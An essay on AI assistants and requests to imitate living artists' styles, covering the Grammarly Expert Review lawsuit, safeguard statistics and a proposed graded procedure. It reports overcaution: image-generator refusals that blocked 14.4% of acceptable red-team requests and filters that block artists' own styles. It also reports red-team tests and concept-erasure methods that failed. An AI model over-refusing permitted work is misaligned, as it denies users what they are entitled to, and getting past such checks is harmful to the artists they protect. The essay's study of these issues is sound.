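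Removing the artist from the model has so far been no more reliable. Minh Pham, Kelly Marshall and colleagues tested several methods meant to stop a trained image generator from producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style. They recovered the concepts from all of the altered models. Filters on music services can fail too. The plaintiffs suing Suno found that its filter let some musicians' names through.

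Checking the finished output helps. For the 2.0 system card, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged that 685 of them did. A check of the prompt caught 529 of these, or 77.2%. A check of the picture caught 598, or 87.3%, and the two together caught 658, or 96.1%. If the checks had failed independently of each other, they would both have missed about

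685 × 0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 20

pictures. They missed 27, so some pictures are hard for both. When the model reasoned before drawing, fewer pictures broke the rules, but the prompt check caught only 47.8% of those that did.

Those tests covered categories such as violence and hate, which a program can often recognise without knowing who made the picture. To detect a living artist's style, a program needs examples from every artist it protects and a score that distinguishes each one from artists with similar styles. The most widely used style score often can't make that distinction, so a style check on outputs would let many imitations through and block some original work.

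Stricter refusals also block requests that the rules allow. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on prompts from outside testers who were trying to defeat its safeguards. With only the checks on prompts and pictures running, the system produced forbidden content in 4.5% of the relevant tests and blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden content fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The extra refusals mostly affect requests near the boundary of what the rules allow, and a student's request that names a living photographer is likely to be close to it.

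### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

A company can also use a living person's name without imitating anything distinctive about their work. Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025 for customers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), when a customer submitted a text, the service displayed that it was "Applying ideas from" a named person, such as the investigative journalist Julia Angwin or Stephen King. Short comments then appeared beside the text under that person's name. Typical ones were "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". A click brought up a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert.

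Grammarly had not asked the experts. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, discovered that he was one of them and wrote about it in Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Angwin learned from the article that she was another. The company first let people opt out by email. On March 11, 2026, its owner, Superhuman, announced that it was disabling the feature. Angwin filed a class action the same day for what she believes are at least hundreds of people.

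Her claims rest on the publicity laws of New York and California and on unjust enrichment, and she has pointed out that at least 25 states have similar statutes (Language Log, *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*). Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised but called the claims meritless in a statement to Times Higher Education (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026). He added that few people had used the feature. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

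The four questions have unusually clear answers for a comment such as "Sharpen the opening". The comment probably didn't depend on Angwin's data, because any editing guide contains the same advice. It doesn't repeat a passage of hers, and no reader would recognise her in it. Only the label identifies her, so her case rests almost entirely on the use of her name. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, makes the same distinction between copyright, which concerns copied work, and publicity law, which concerns the commercial use of an identity.

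John Kaag, a philosophy professor, argued in Times Higher Education that Grammarly used the names to make machine-written feedback seem more credible, and he dismissed Superhuman's possible defence that "inspired by" told customers the truth. According to the complaint, a student who got a bad grade after following the advice might also blame Angwin. PR Daily's *Grammarly CEO defends tool that cloned journalists in podcast interview* reports that Mehrotra later defended the idea by saying that some users want feedback from people they admire. That plausibly explains why customers liked the feature, but it also supports Angwin's view that her name had commercial value.

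Newton's article also raises the question of how different Expert Review was from what every other AI company does. If a user asks a chatbot how Angwin might edit a paragraph, it will answer, and the wording could be identical. But that user chose the name and knows that a machine is answering, whereas the company behind Expert Review chose the names, displayed them and charged for access. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes the problem as an identity becoming part of what is being sold. An assistant that answers a user's own question about Angwin is in a much safer position, as long as it doesn't write as though she were speaking.

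### Three answers to a request for someone's style

Some people think an assistant should simply comply with a request for a living person's style. They argue that nobody owns a style and that artists have always learned by imitating one another. If a person may paint in Ines's grey-green, they see no reason why a machine shouldn't do it for someone. Real harms, such as forged signatures and fake endorsements, come from particular uses, and the law already punishes many of those. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in 2025. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm, although it kept the block on living artists.

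The argument's weak point is its comparison with a human imitator. A person needs years to learn someone else's style and can then produce only so much work in it. Fine-tuning has made it easy to copy a style in bulk, which nobody could do before. The argument also assumes that artists can find and challenge the harmful uses. Ryan (2026), in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, objects that companies like Grammarly leave it to the people they harm to stop them.

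Those who think assistants should refuse these requests argue first that the output can substitute for the artist's own work. Someone who asks for a picture in the style of a named illustrator often wants what she sells, but she has neither agreed to supply it nor been paid. Since one model can serve millions of such requests, no individual can negotiate with the people making them. Refusing is a small inconvenience to the user, who can still describe the picture. There may also be a legal reason to refuse. An interviewee in GZERO Media's coverage of the Ghibli trend suggested that a court could be less willing to find fair use if a company built and marketed a model to imitate a particular author.

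Refusing every request for a living person's style also blocks critics, students, parodists and an illustrator who types her own name. It does little about competition from generated work in general, since thousands of pictures that imitate nobody in particular can also take her commissions. A rule limited to living artists would make a style available on the day its artist died, when the family might most need the income from it. It would also let a user who was refused Miyazaki's style ask for Studio Ghibli's instead.

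As a compromise, the assistant can give the user the general features of the style and leave out the person. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained about blocked requests. A reply explained that the user had asked for the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer, and suggested describing that style with adjectives and photographic terms instead, with a sample prompt. Under the Model Spec's similar advice on refusals, the assistant should briefly explain what it can't do and then help with as much as it can.

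Replacing a living person's name with general features of their style works if many people share those features. Hundreds of photographers use golden light and hard shadows, but a long enough list of features may fit only one of them, and then the description identifies that photographer much as a name would. The assistant can check by trying to name several other people whose work fits the description equally well. If it can't, it should drop a feature or two.

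Leaving out the artist's name can also hide where the style came from. A user who receives "sun-drenched street photography with layered figures" may never learn that Webb exists, and so never buy one of Webb's books. An artist who wants credit more than control may prefer an imitation that names them to a description that doesn't.

### Asking the person first

Consent avoids much of this dispute. Kaag, the philosopher who criticised Grammarly, spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for his own chatbot at a company called Rebind, which gives readers his actual words, under contract and with attribution. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* describes another company's offer of $2,000 to its writer to do the same with permission. In music, Universal and Udio agreed in October 2025 to build a licensed service, and Suno's agreement with Warner requires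 artists to opt in before their names and voices are used.

Companies offer licensing deals mainly to people whose names attract customers, so an unknown illustrator may never receive one. If someone declines, a rival service may still imitate them without paying, which weakens their bargaining position. The contract may also be with the wrong party, as when a record label agrees on a singer's behalf.

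An opt-out rule looks similar to an opt-in rule but puts the burden on the people whose names are used. Suppose a service uses 500 people's names without telling them, and 20 hear about it and object. Under an opt-out rule, the service keeps the other 480 names. Under an opt-in rule, it starts with none and adds only those of people who agree. Most of the 480 expressed no view, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how many people mind. Grammarly's opt-out email address had this weakness, and so does OpenAI's opt-out for public figures, although well-known people are at least more likely to hear of it.

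### A graded procedure

None of the three answers is right for every request, because they attend to different things. An assistant can do better by checking a few facts in order and changing only the part of the answer that causes a problem:

1. **Consent.** If the person is the user, or has agreed to this use, the assistant should help. It should ask for proof when the request involves a realistic voice or face.
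2. **Repetition.** If the answer would reproduce a substantial part of an existing work, the assistant should offer a short quotation, a summary or something new instead.
3. **Recognition.** If people who know the person would believe they were hearing or seeing them, the assistant needs consent. A shared manner alone doesn't require it.
4. **Deception.** If someone who saw only the output could be misled about who made it or what the person thinks, the assistant should change whatever misleads, and decline if it can't.
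5. **Use.** If the user plans to sell the result in competition with the person or to advertise with it, the assistant should offer features that several people share, and suggest a licence or a commission.

These steps don't include checking whether the output depended on the person's data, because nobody can determine that for a commercial model while a user waits. A rough substitute is to ask how many people work in the requested style. The fewer there are, the more cautious the assistant should be at the last step.

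The law also has no step of its own, because a chatbot can't decide a legal case. The second step covers the clearest copyright cases, and the next three cover much of what judges consider in disputes over identity. A careful company would still need local legal advice, because an imitation that is legal in one state may be unlawful in another.

Because users can lie about what they intend, only the last step depends on their stated purpose, and that step covers the least dangerous outputs. Someone who falsely claims to be working on a school project could get a picture in an illustrator's style, but not a singer's voice. The assistant should ask about purpose only when the answer would change its response, so that users don't have to explain harmless requests such as one for a limerick.

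The four approaches would handle seven difficult requests as follows:

| Request | Allow | Refuse | Generalise | Graded procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem after a living poet, for study | Write it | Decline | Write a poem with similar features, no poet named | Write it and name the poet |
| Parody of a living novelist | Write it | Decline, or make an exception | Parody the genre | Write it, with the joke obvious |
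| Song in a living singer's voice, for an advert | Imitate the manner; voice disputed | Decline | Write a new jingle in the genre | Decline the voice without the singer's consent |
| Mix of three living illustrators | Draw it | Decline | Draw what the three share | Draw it for private use; widen the mix for sale |
| Obscure artist with few works online | Try it | Decline, if the filter has the name | Describe the features | Admit ignorance; be stricter if the user supplies the works |
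| User's own style | Help | May decline by mistake | Lose the style | Help |
| Columnist's opinion on a new event | Write the column | Decline | Give arguments without the columnist | Report known views and mark any prediction |

### Seven requests

A student who asks for a poem after a living poet wants to see how the poet's work is put together. The assistant can write new lines, explain which habits it borrowed, such as a refusal to rhyme or a turn in the last sentence, and title the result "after" the poet, as writers have long done. It should not fill the poem with the poet's own lines. Generalising the style would defeat the purpose, because a poem with "short lines and plain words" teaches the student nothing about this poet in particular. The case for refusing is weakest here, because a classroom exercise takes no sales from anyone. If the student later wants to sell a collection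 in the same style, the last step applies and the answer changes.

A parody works only if people recognise its target. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1994, in a dispute over 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", when it held that a commercial parody can be fair use and needs to borrow enough to make its target recognisable. Banning the styles of living people would protect famous novelists from mockery, which isn't a good reason for a ban. When parodying a novelist, the assistant should exaggerate enough that nobody mistakes the passage for the novelist's own, and should avoid inventing misconduct that a reader might believe. A spoken parody in a cloned voice is riskier, because a listener may hear ten seconds of it with no context. The assistant can keep the joke by using an obvious impression instead of a cloned voice.

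**A song in a living singer's voice for an advert** is the easiest of the seven. Even people who think style should be free to imitate can agree to refuse, since a voice that listeners take for the singer's is part of that singer's likeness, and juries made advertisers pay Bette Midler and Tom Waits for imitating theirs. The assistant can write a new jingle or a brief for a session singer, but it has to be careful with the brief, because asking for "a gravelly man who half-sings like a carnival barker at closing time" could lead to the same lawsuit as naming the singer.

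A mix of three living illustrators can still resemble each of them, though the user may believe that mixing removes the problem. In a simplified model, an equal mix of three unrelated styles has a similarity score of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each illustrator, and a mix in proportions of 70, 20 and 10 scores 0.95 with the first. The user can't see or set the real proportions. The resemblance hardly matters for a private birthday card. For a picture book that will be sold beside the illustrators' own books, the assistant should start from features they share with many others, or suggest commissioning one of them. There is some case for refusing outright here, because the user has named the very people who might have been hired.

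An obscure artist with a handful of works online is probably far below the imitation threshold, so a model asked to imitate her by name will make up a style. Allowing the request then harms her by attaching her name to a style that isn't hers. A filter built from a list of well-known artists won't catch the request. The assistant should say that it doesn't know her work. If the user uploads ten of her drawings, the model may imitate her well, and nearly everything distinctive in the result will come from her. The assistant can describe her technique or help the user practise it, but she needs more protection from generated imitations than a famous painter with hundreds of followers does, because hardly anyone else makes work like hers.

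**A user's own style** should be easy to allow, but a rule that blocks living artists' names also blocks requests from the artists themselves. An illustrator who wanted to try out a composition in her own style could not ask for it by name. For text, the assistant can take the user's word. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, it should assume that users have the right to supply the material they paste in for it to transform. Cloning a voice justifies a check, such as asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud. An artist who has sold the copyright in a drawing may not be free to have a machine reproduce it, though she can still work in the same style.

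**A request for a named columnist's opinion on a new event** is the closest to Expert Review. Suppose a user asks what an economics columnist thinks of a tax announced this morning, which she hasn't written about. A first-person column would attribute invented views to a living person, and someone who came across it elsewhere might believe they were hers. Refusing would be unhelpful, because people are entitled to discuss what public writers think. Generalising would give arguments for and against the tax, which the user didn't ask for. The assistant should summarise what she has published on similar taxes, with dates, and then offer a prediction in its own words, such as "she opposed the 2019 version because it fell on renters, so she may object to this one". If the prediction is wrong, the user will know that the mistake was the assistant's.
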